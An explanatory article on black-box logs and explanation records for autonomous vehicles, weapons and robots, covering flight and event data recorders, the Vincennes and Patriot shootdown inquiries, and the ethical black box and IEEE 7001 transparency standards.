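# Audit trails and explanation records for autonomous weapons and vehicles

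## What a black-box log records and what it means to ask why

An audit trail, or log, is a time-stamped record of a system's inputs, internal states, outputs and human interventions. Airliners have carried such records in their "black boxes" for decades. When a driverless car hits someone or a weapon strikes the wrong target, investigators use the log to reconstruct what the machine did and, if they can, why. Some systems also store an explanation record, in which software or people state, at the time or afterwards, why the system acted.

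An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions. An autonomous weapon does the comparable part of an attack, which William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force legal officer, describes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) as searching for, identifying and deciding to engage a target. Boothby notes that some existing weapons have elements of this, and that fully autonomous ones are foreseeable. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. Software logs cannot record the part of that decision that takes place in the person's head.

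### Flight recorders and event data recorders

Large airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements from the aircraft, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores speech and other sounds from the flight deck. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, says in its guide *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* that newly built aircraft must monitor at least 88 parameters, such as altitude, airspeed and heading. Some recorders track more than 1,000 others, such as flap position and autopilot mode. The flight data recorder holds 25 hours of data, which investigators can use to animate the last moments of a flight. The NTSB calls the recordings one of many tools for determining probable cause.

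Measurements show what the aircraft did, but investigators depend heavily on voice recordings to learn what the crew noticed and intended. In a near miss at San Francisco in July 2017, an Air Canada crew lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. Investigators still identified several serious safety issues, but they had no direct evidence of how the crew made decisions or perceived its surroundings. The Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) recounts the case and raises the minimum recording time on new aircraft from 2 hours to 25. The NTSB also wants cameras in the cockpit, and argues in *Install Crash Resistant Recorders*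 that video would have helped establish what crews did in crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia.

Cars carry a much smaller device, an event data recorder (EDR), which stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash and saves them only if the impact passes a set threshold or an airbag fires. A car that brakes for no reason and hits nothing would normally leave no EDR record. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, estimates in *Event Data Recorders* (2024) that 99.5 percent of model year 2021 light vehicles have a recorder that meets its standard, which lists 15 mandatory data elements. The original rule required 5 seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. A study for the agency found that this window missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes and 88 percent of road departures. The new rule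 requires 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 speed readings instead of ten. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), carmakers must phase in the change between September 2028 and September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers.

Neither kind of recorder stores reasons, but this mattered little for the machines they were built for, because engineers had documented how a pedal controls a throttle. An investigator who knows the pedal position can work out what the engine should have done, compare that with what it did, and distinguish a mechanical fault from a driver pressing the wrong pedal. To learn why the driver pressed the pedal, investigators relied on interviews. In 2010 NHTSA began collecting EDR data from Toyotas to investigate alleged unintended acceleration, and it says the resulting study helped determine the root cause of each crash.

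This arrangement does not work for a learned driving system, because the software makes the driver's choices and no engineer wrote the rule it uses to make them. The US standard does not require an EDR to store whether driver-assistance features were on. The NTSB told the regulator that fully understanding crashes with such features would require more data, and the regulator deferred the matter to a possible future rule. Researchers have proposed an "ethical black box" for every robot, and UN rules of 2026 require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

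### Where a log can tap a driving system

How much a log can record about a decision depends on how the software is built. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides a modular system into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) produce raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with positions and types, and prediction forecasts where each object will move over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. At each handover, a log can record data that people can read. If the car ran a red light, the log shows whether perception misidentified the light or planning failed to act on a correct identification, which is why Kapse rates these systems as easier to debug.

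An end-to-end model is one learned network that maps sensor data to driving actions, with few or no stages that people can read. The idea dates back at least to ALVINN, a 1989 road-following system that passed a coarse camera image and laser readings through a layer of 29 hidden units to an output that set the turn. Modern versions are much larger. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, treat the 2024 release of Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12 as the turning point, when a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code, although drivers of the consumer version must still supervise it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the same approach.

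A recorder can easily capture the sensor data that enters such a model and the driving command that leaves it. It could also store the activations, the numbers that the units inside the network pass to one another. But nobody assigned a meaning to ALVINN's twenty-nine hidden units in advance, so anyone who reads their activations has to work out afterwards what each unit responds to. Activations also disappear fast. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in AI systems generally by how quickly it decays, and puts activations first because the processor may overwrite them within a single request. Recovering them usually requires recording equipment installed before the incident.

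Many designs fall between the two types. Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo points out, in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, so engineers can keep separate modules and still let error signals flow back through all of them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a network. Its components exchange learned embeddings, which are unlabeled lists of numbers, and also produce objects, semantic attributes and road elements that engineers can inspect. A log can copy the object list, but the embeddings also feed into the driving decision, so the list may omit the deciding factor.

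Waymo adds a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, so a log could also record the path, the result of the check and the limit involved. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures", where "black box" means a system whose workings nobody can follow rather than a data recorder. Waymo competes with the firms that build such systems, and Axios observed that the standards Waymo recommends favour its own head start. Still, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes part of Waymo's argument. In remarks quoted by Understanding AI, Elluswamy said Tesla used to work with explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but gave them up because human values were so hard to write as code.

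### The four questions

Asking why a machine acted runs together several different inquiries. It helps to separate four questions:

- What happened?
- Which internal state led to the action?
- Why did the system reach that state?
- Why did people design, configure and use it that way?

Take an invented case. A driverless car with a modular system is travelling at 50 km/h on a clear road in low winter sun. It brakes to a standstill for the shadow of a tree, and the car behind runs into it. The log reads:

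| Time (seconds) | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Vehicle | Speed 50 km/h, brake off |
| 0.10 | Camera | Image stored |
| 0.10 | Lidar | Nothing above the road surface in lane |
| 0.15 | Perception | Object 17: stationary obstacle in lane, 30 m ahead, confidence 0.62 |
| 0.20 | Planning | Obstacle confidence above threshold of 0.60; path chosen: full stop |
| 0.25 | Control | Brake command 80 percent |
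| 2.30 | Vehicle | Speed 0 km/h |
| 3.10 | Vehicle | Impact from behind |

The vehicle entries show what happened, and an ordinary EDR would supply most of them. The internal state that led to the braking is object 17, whose confidence just cleared the threshold. Investigators can check this with a counterfactual test, in which they change one recorded input or internal state and rerun the system to see whether the decision changes. Here they delete object 17 and rerun the planner. If the car no longer stops, object 17 caused the braking.

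It is harder to explain why the perception module reported an obstacle. The log holds the image and the label but nothing in between, because the module is a learned network. Investigators have to run the stored image through the same software version (a replay), then lighten the shadow and run it again. If object 17 disappears, the shadow caused the detection. This test doesn't explain why the network mistakes dark patches for solid objects. The answer may lie in its training images, which perhaps included few winter afternoons.

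The log records the threshold of 0.60, but not who chose it or on what evidence. It also doesn't show why the engineers let a camera detection stop the car when the lidar had found nothing, or why the operator sent the car out in low sun. The answers are in the company's test reports, change records and approvals.

If the same car used an end-to-end model, the log would have no perception or planning rows. It would hold the image, the lidar data, the brake command and perhaps a mass of unlabelled activations. Investigators could still lighten the shadow and rerun the model, and they might well show that the shadow caused the braking. But without a readable intermediate state, they could not easily tell whether the model had represented the shadow as an obstacle, a pothole or something that fits no named category.

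All of this assumes that someone kept the right software and will let investigators use it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a replay can differ from the original run because of random seeds, changed settings or later updates. The weights (the numbers a network learns in training) and the training data last longest, but they usually stay with the developer, so the people first harmed by a failure often can't get the evidence that best explains it. Nobody has yet tried Dehghantanha and Homayoun's proposed framework across a body of real investigations.

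For a decision-support system, the same questions apply to the operator as well as the software. A log that stores only the recommendation and the approval leaves out what the screen displayed, how long the operator looked at it and what else the operator knew.

### Records, explanations and faithfulness

Someone who asks why a system acted can find a record, a post-hoc explanation or a stated reason. The entries in the table above are a record, which the system produced while driving, whether or not anyone later asked about them. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the decision produced afterward by a method that played no part in it, such as a heat map of the image regions that seem to have mattered, or an engineer's guess. A stated reason is text that a model generates before or alongside an action to explain it. If the car had printed "slowing for obstacle ahead" as it braked, that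 text would be a stated reason, and once stored it would also be an explanation record.

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision. Suppose a pedestrian was standing on the kerb when the car stopped. "It braked for the pedestrian" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the system still brakes when investigators replay the recording with the pedestrian edited out. "It braked for an obstacle" is faithful even though the road was clear, because the system braked for object 17, an obstacle it had wrongly detected. Investigators need the faithful explanation even, and perhaps especially, when it describes a mistake.

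In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Momchil Tomov, an engineer at the driverless-car company Motional, describes a test vehicle that kept stopping near a traffic cone. Its operator assumed that the cone was the cause. This was a reasonable explanation, but when the team tested the counterfactual by removing the cone, the car still stopped. A display that tied the planner's decisions to readable concepts showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

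### Justified trust

Engineers often offer logs and explanations as reasons to trust a machine, but people can trust a machine too much or too little. Trust is justified when it matches the system's reliability, so that people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following its output when it is wrong.

If a system's yes-or-no advice is right 90 times in 100, two users who each accept it 90 times can make different numbers of correct decisions. One might accept all 90 correct answers and overrule all 10 mistakes, making 100 correct decisions. The other might accept 80 correct answers and all 10 mistakes, and overrule 10 correct answers, making 80 correct decisions. Accepting everything would give 90, and choosing ten answers to overrule at random would give 82 on average. Measuring only how often people accept the advice would not distinguish the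 two users. An explanation helps the second user only if it makes the ten mistakes easier to identify. If it makes all 100 answers more convincing, the user will probably accept more of them, including every mistake.

Boothby expects states to treat the trustworthiness of military AI as a matter of degree and to require more of it where an error would do more harm. He suggests that a decision to use a nuclear weapon may require absolute confidence. Boothby also doubts that good test results are enough when nobody can explain how the system reached them, because it may have found the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a detector that had learned to find pedestrians by their shadows would do well on a sunny test track, but that result would be poor evidence of how it performs under cloud.

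## Weapon recordings from the Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot in 2003

Two American air-defence systems, Aegis on the cruiser USS Vincennes and the land-based Patriot, shot down the wrong aircraft. Both ran on rules that people had written, not on a learned network like the one that mistook a shadow for an obstacle in the invented case above. Investigators could check each system's behaviour against its rules, but the crews' actions were harder to explain.

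On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, whose findings appear in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

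### What the Vincennes recorded

Aegis connects a long-range radar to computers that track aircraft, display them to the crew and direct missiles. The computers wrote radar, command and weapons-control data to magnetic tape. Analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, received the tapes within three days and copied all but a fraction of one non-critical tape. They could use the data to follow the airliner's position, height and speed second by second, and to see many of the buttons that operators pressed. The tapes show that one operator pressed a button more than twenty times to request radar guidance for the missiles, because a colleague had not finished the steps to authorize it.

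The tapes also held signals from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radar station sends a query and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Mode II codes are military, while civil and military aircraft both use Mode III. More than nine hours after the shooting, the Vincennes sent its superiors a message that still described a descending fighter. The US Department of Defense report makes it possible to set that message against the tapes:

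| Item | Ship's message, 16:30 GMT | Tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 at impact |
| Trend | Descending | Climbing from take-off to impact |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots at launch, 383 at impact |
| Course | 185 degrees | 211 degrees shortly before launch |
| Military IFF code | Mode II, 1100 | None |
| Shared IFF code | Mode III, 6675 | Mode III, 6760 |
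| Aircraft type | F-14 | None; Aegis could not identify types |

Early public statements repeated the errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. The airliner was in fact inside the 20-nautical-mile-wide corridor, a little over 3 miles from its centreline.

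The figure of 7,800 feet may have come from the falling wreckage. One operator remembered it from the moment of impact, but Fogarty found that the aircraft fell through that height 33 seconds later. Another operator recalled the same figure from before the impact and told the inquiry it was one "I haven't been able to get out of my mind".

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*, the ship's main radar had broken down a month earlier, which gave some reason to question the equipment. Sailors had repaired the radar by 6 June, however, and Fogarty's analysts found no anomalies in the July data. Witnesses on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had also seen the aircraft climb and read a civil-type code.

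The Vincennes's crew had correct readings on the airliner for most of its flight. In recorded radio warnings, they gave its height as 7,000 feet, then 9,000, then 10,000, which matched the tapes. Fogarty concluded that Captain William Rogers received correct ranges and heights until about 06:53:45 GMT, when the airliner was 15 nautical miles away. Rogers turned the firing key 20 seconds later.

The recordings were weakest for those 20 seconds. Analysts could not extract data from the display system, so they could not determine what Rogers or his two senior advisers did at their consoles. The ship taped more than a dozen voice channels, but the list in a less censored copy of the US Department of Defense report omits internal nets 15 and 16, which the crew used to pass information to Rogers. Fogarty had to reconstruct the reports of a descent largely from witnesses' memories and testimony.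 He also lacked the airliner's black box, which the United States had asked Iran to provide.

### Rival explanations of the crew's error

The tapes show that an operator labelled Flight 655 "assumed enemy" by hand, following a standing order for aircraft heading out to sea from Bandar Abbas. The ship's computers were set to apply that label automatically if an aircraft was flying above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, among other conditions. The airliner was far below both limits.

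The F-14 identification began with the Mode II code. The ship's identification supervisor read IFF replies on a separate indicator, which picked up replies from a set place and did not automatically follow a moving aircraft. According to the US Department of Defense report, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the indicator stayed set to the area near the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered the query, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. This account is plausible, but nobody established which aircraft replied. The tapes cannot confirm the Mode II reading, because the command computers held only IFF signals they had matched to a track.

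The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. Fogarty asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people already convinced of a situation unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The main source of the reports was the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who had heard the F-14 announcement and thought the officer in charge of the air-defence team was weak. The room was also chaotic, with loose equipment falling from the desks after the ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear.

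General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, found this explanation the most reasonable, because the coordinator's console would have displayed a rising height. But a simple slip would also explain why the coordinator's reports didn't match the display. Fogarty himself acknowledged that the coordinator might have called out ranges that listeners mistook for heights, or swapped the two numbers when reading the console. Crowe called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake" and wrote that the inquiry had not satisfactorily reconciled it with the data.

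*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a later Navy history, attributes the confusion to a track number. Cox writes that Rogers asked for an update on track 4474, and the crew correctly replied that it was descending at 450 knots. By then, however, 4474 was a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, descending to an aircraft carrier. Cox directed the Navy's historical command and drew on Fogarty's report and a 2012 book by a Joint Chiefs of Staff historian.

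The tapes confirm that the track numbers changed. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474. USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and at 06:48 the Vincennes's computers adopted that number and dropped their own. Three minutes later the British warship HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, and the system gave its speed as 448 knots. This was close to the 445 knots in the ship's message and well above the airliner's speed at the time, which was about 360 knots.

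The match in speed is hard to dismiss, but the timing fits Cox's account poorly. Track 4474 was at 11,900 feet, not 7,800. It disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, no later than about 06:53:45. According to Fogarty, Rogers was receiving correct altitudes until then. But one operator remembered the descent starting earlier, when the airliner was between 25 and 20 miles away.

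Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover" because two aircraft had never held the same track number at the same time. But the captain, Rogers, could still have kept using an old number after the computers had changed it. A thesis from June 1992, whose abstract is reproduced by The Black Vault, found statistical support for the track-number argument. It relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who was making that argument in his own defence. Data from his console might have shown which track he had selected, and a recording of the internal nets would probably have captured any question he asked about it.

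Officials also disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci as saying that even taken together, the errors did not change the picture decisively. Investigators could not remove the false report and have Rogers decide again to see whether he would still fire.

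The closest comparison is USS Sides, whose captain also heard that the aircraft was an F-14 but judged it no threat. Sides was not in a gunfight, though, and the airliner was not heading towards it. Aboard the Vincennes, one officer stood and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement, and the engagement continued.

The inquiry was more useful on design. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not display height, so they had to look at a smaller readout or ask someone. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding height to the screens and find a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. According to Cox, the Pentagon initially removed from the published report the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters.

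### How Patriot classified a British Tornado

In the Patriot case, software misidentified an aircraft. A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where computers classify objects in the air and display them to the crew as symbols. Late on 22 March 2003 GMT, early in the Iraq war, a US Army battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, returning to its base in Kuwait, and killed both of its crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British Board of Inquiry's findings.

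The software recognized anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions, by comparing an object's flight profile and other characteristics with set criteria. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado met the criteria as it began to descend towards the base, and the Patriot crew's screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the object and got no reply. Their rules of engagement let them fire on such a missile in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide.

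Both the aircraft and the battery contributed to the lack of a reply. The battery was working properly in Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, but the Tornado did not answer. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The Board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and found that some such failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

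The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a fuller view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

### What evidence the Patriot inquiries had

The British Board had the Tornado's accident data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The US Army ran its own investigations at the same time, and the Ministry of Defence says the two sides shared information openly. The list of the Board's evidence includes no recording from the battery. The Board knew that the battery's Mode 4 equipment had worked throughout the engagement and that the Mode 1 codes were missing, but it could have learned this from stored data, an inspection or the crew.

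US Central Command concluded that a transponder failure led the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That announcement does not describe the evidence, and the US inquiry reports are classified. The public record therefore does not show whether either inquiry recovered the battery's radar tracks or what its screens displayed.

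MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports a competing theory from Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT. He suggested that Patriot batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals, and that the software might then have created false targets and matched them to real aircraft. Recorded radar signals could help test this theory by showing whether a false target had appeared next to the Tornado. The British findings do not depend on a false target, because the Tornado's own flight profile met the criteria for a missile.

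### Crews trained to trust the system

In early April 2003 Patriot missiles also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the main combat phase. Nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent. This small sample covers only the occasions when crews fired, so it does not show how often Patriot misclassified aircraft.

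The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot a substantial success in the war but criticized how the Army had used it. According to the summary quoted by MIT Technology Review, the batteries operated largely automatically and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, when people have little time to judge each target. The Board also found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly and that batteries had little contact with other systems tracking friendly aircraft. It recommended involving operators more and giving them more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

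John Hawley, of the US Army Research Laboratory, examined how crews came to rely so heavily on Patriot. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, had requested the study because he was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". In 2004 Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Hawley concluded that Patriot operators had gradually become supervisors of an automatic system, while the Army went on training them to master routines. Crews practised the drills until they did them well and took this as proof that they were ready for combat. They had much less practice at judging a confusing situation or doubting what the screen showed.

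Hawley quotes a finding by the Army's own board of inquiry that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key control positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias, a form of over-reliance that researchers have also studied in the laboratory. He did not compare crews trained in different ways, so he could not measure how far better training would have reduced the risk. His study does show that the Patriot operators on whom the Tornado's crew depended were doing roughly what the Army had taught them.

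### Criticizing a written rule

The British Board could explain Patriot's decision from the rule its software applied. It knew which characteristics the software looked for and found that the Tornado had them. It could also work out from the rule that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. In a learned system, investigators would normally need a counterfactual test, with the reply added, to establish this. The public summary does not give the limits for speed, height or angle of descent, so its readers cannot tell whether the Tornado met the criteria easily or only just.

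Because the Board knew the rule, it could also identify what was wrong with it. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Board also criticized the rules of engagement for not doing enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. Central Command blamed the transponder in its announcement, but the fault was so dangerous partly because the software treated a missing transponder reply as a sign of a hostile missile.

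The summary does not explain who chose such broad criteria or why nobody narrowed them before the war. Patriot's operational tests had already revealed misclassification problems, according to Hawley, but developers did not fully address them in software upgrades, and the information did not reach operator training.

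## The proposal for an ethical black box in every robot

After the Vincennes shooting, investigators could check the crew's memories against tapes from the ship's computers. Many robots that work among the public keep no comparable log. In July 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry a device like a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal status. They named the device, which makes no moral judgements itself, the "ethical black box" because they thought it would be unethical to leave it out.

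Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, argued that a recorder would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, and that robots without one were unlikely to win public trust. Winfield (2017) made a stronger claim in a blog post also called *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, writing that proper investigation is impossible without the device. Winfield and Jirotka (2018) were more cautious in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, where they wrote that a recorder would make it much easier to find out why a robot acted, but would not guarantee an answer.

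*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), by Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, uses an invented case to show how they expected investigators to use the data. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen while her care robot wanders about without raising the alarm. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its navigation sensors were producing errors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. It has no entry for the fall. The investigators need a cleaner's account to explain the sensor errors. The cleaner has already told them about wiping the whole robot with disinfectant every week, and they conclude that this almost certainly damaged the sensors. They link the findings using why-because analysis, which checks each causal link with a counterfactual test.

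### The draft standard of 2022

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents version 0.1 of an open standard for robots that interact with people. By then the team had built recorders for two robots, MIRO and the small wheeled e-puck, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The draft covers only the data and their format, so it doesn't settle who may read a log.

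A recorder holds one "meta data" record, one "data data" record and many "robot data" records. The meta data record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person with contact details. The data data record works like a table of contents, giving the number of robot data records, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the place where the next one will go. Robot data records hold the log itself, in fields with four-character labels:

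| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| botT | Time on the robot's own clock |
| actD, actV | Value demanded of a motor; value it actually reached |
| tchS, irSe, lfSe | Touch, infrared and line-following sensors |
| gyrV, accV, tmpV | Rotation, acceleration, temperature |
| micI, camF | Sound clip; still image |
| txtC, txtR | Command to the robot; its reply |
| decC | Code for a decision, with an optional reason |
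| batL, wifi | Battery level; Wi-Fi status and signal strength |
| sysX | Anything the manufacturer chooses to add |
| chkS | Checksum |

The draft requires only two of these fields, the robot's time and the checksum, so a manufacturer could follow it without logging any of the robot's decisions.

The checksum is a number calculated from a record's contents and is used to detect accidental damage. It offers little protection against tampering because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method, so anyone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match. When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data records first, and the draft sets no minimum period that a recorder must cover. Investigators of the San Francisco near miss had no cockpit audio because it had been overwritten.

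By default, the recorder samples motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and saves a camera image every ten seconds or less often. It logs commands as they arrive. A few invented lines, for a wheeled robot in a hospital corridor, show the result:

| Record | Time | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| RD 87 | 10:15:30.0 | actV left wheel 90, right wheel 90; irSe right side 5; decC 0001: path clear |
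| RD 88 | 10:15:32.0 | actV left wheel 20, right wheel 90; irSe right side 140; decC 0007: obstacle detected |
| RD 89 | 10:15:33.4 | txtC: Halt |
| RD 90 | 10:15:34.0 | actV left wheel 0, right wheel 0; irSe right side 140; decC 0002: user command |
| RD 91 | 10:15:35.0 | camF: still image |

The robot turned left at about 10:15:32 and recorded an obstacle as the reason. The reading from the right-hand sensor supports this, but the image was taken three seconds later and may not show what the sensor detected. Investigators would also need the manufacturer's list of codes to learn that 0007 means "turn left", because the draft lets each manufacturer choose its own numbers.

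Sampling every two seconds may suit a slow indoor robot, but a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time. In the earlier example of the car that braked for a shadow, the brake command came only 0.15 seconds after the camera image, so the whole decision could fall between two records. Winfield and Jirotka expected driverless vehicles and drones to need their own standards.

The draft also requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Its authors suggest that a robot could consult its log to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge in a footnote that this would break the rule.

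### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

The engineering association IEEE (2021) took a broader approach in its standard 7001-2021, which sets measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, including those that are only software. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the earlier draft in *IEEE P7001*. They define transparency as honest information, relevant to the causes of an action, in a form that its audience can understand. The draft has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups: users; the general public and bystanders; safety certifiers; accident investigators; and lawyers and expert witnesses.

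For users, level 1 is a manual and level 3 is a robot that can explain what it just did. At level 4 it can also answer "what would you do if...?". The scale for accident investigators is cumulative, so a robot at each level must also meet the ones below. In the drafters' shortened version for robots, it reads:

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | Recording and playback of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
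| 2 | Time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | Log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | Reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualize the log |

Levels 1 and 2 help to establish what happened. Level 3 adds the decision that led to the action, and level 4 is meant to record why the robot made that decision. When the drafters wrote the scale, there was no general logging standard for robots, so few could have reached level 3. The ethical black box draft of 2022 was partly intended to provide such a standard.

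A system complies with the IEEE draft if it reaches level 1 for any one audience. A robot with a good manual and no recorder would therefore qualify, although the drafters say that simply calling it "compliant" would be misleading. They leave designers to choose levels according to the risk. In one example, a company developing a hospital cleaning robot chooses level 3 for investigators, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn, so the company considers logged reasons unnecessary. By the same reasoning, a robot that learned would need level 4 more, but the drafters describe neural networks as especially hard to explain. They also describe no test of whether a logged reason reflects how the robot actually made its decision.

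### The RoboTIPS mock accidents

RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project led by Jirotka, tested the recorder by staging accidents and asking investigators to explain them. The researchers had an advantage over real inquiries because they knew the right answer. *Ethical Standards in robotics and AI* (Winfield, 2019) listed care robots, toys and driverless cars as the three planned cases, but the third trial used an exoskeleton instead.

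RoboTIPS (2025) gives short accounts of the first two. In July 2022, five volunteers in Bristol acted out an accident with Pepper, a humanoid robot programmed with a fixed behaviour. An accident investigation expert and a robot safety expert examined the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the logs, and correctly worked out the robot's role. In June 2023, investigators in Oxford considered a scenario in which a girl had become addictively attached to a robot dog, and a software virus then changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, because acting out psychological harm to a child would have been unethical. The investigators again found the cause of the robot's misbehaviour, but RoboTIPS does not specify which findings came from the log and which came from witnesses.

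The exoskeleton trial, held in Bristol in February 2024, is much better documented. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a volunteer playing Paul, a warehouse worker who wears a powered frame that helps him lift boxes. The frame's recorder was designed to store 12 values once a second, including signals from muscle sensors, commands to the elbow motors, and the position and torque of each elbow. In the story, Paul scuffles with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. The organizers had planned to cut the power during this scene, and did so when Paul was not moving a box.

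Two investigators who knew nothing about the story arrived afterwards. Carl Macrae, who had co-written the project's 2020 paper on investigating robot accidents, led the inquiry with Jack Hughes. They inspected the scene and interviewed six people before examining the log.

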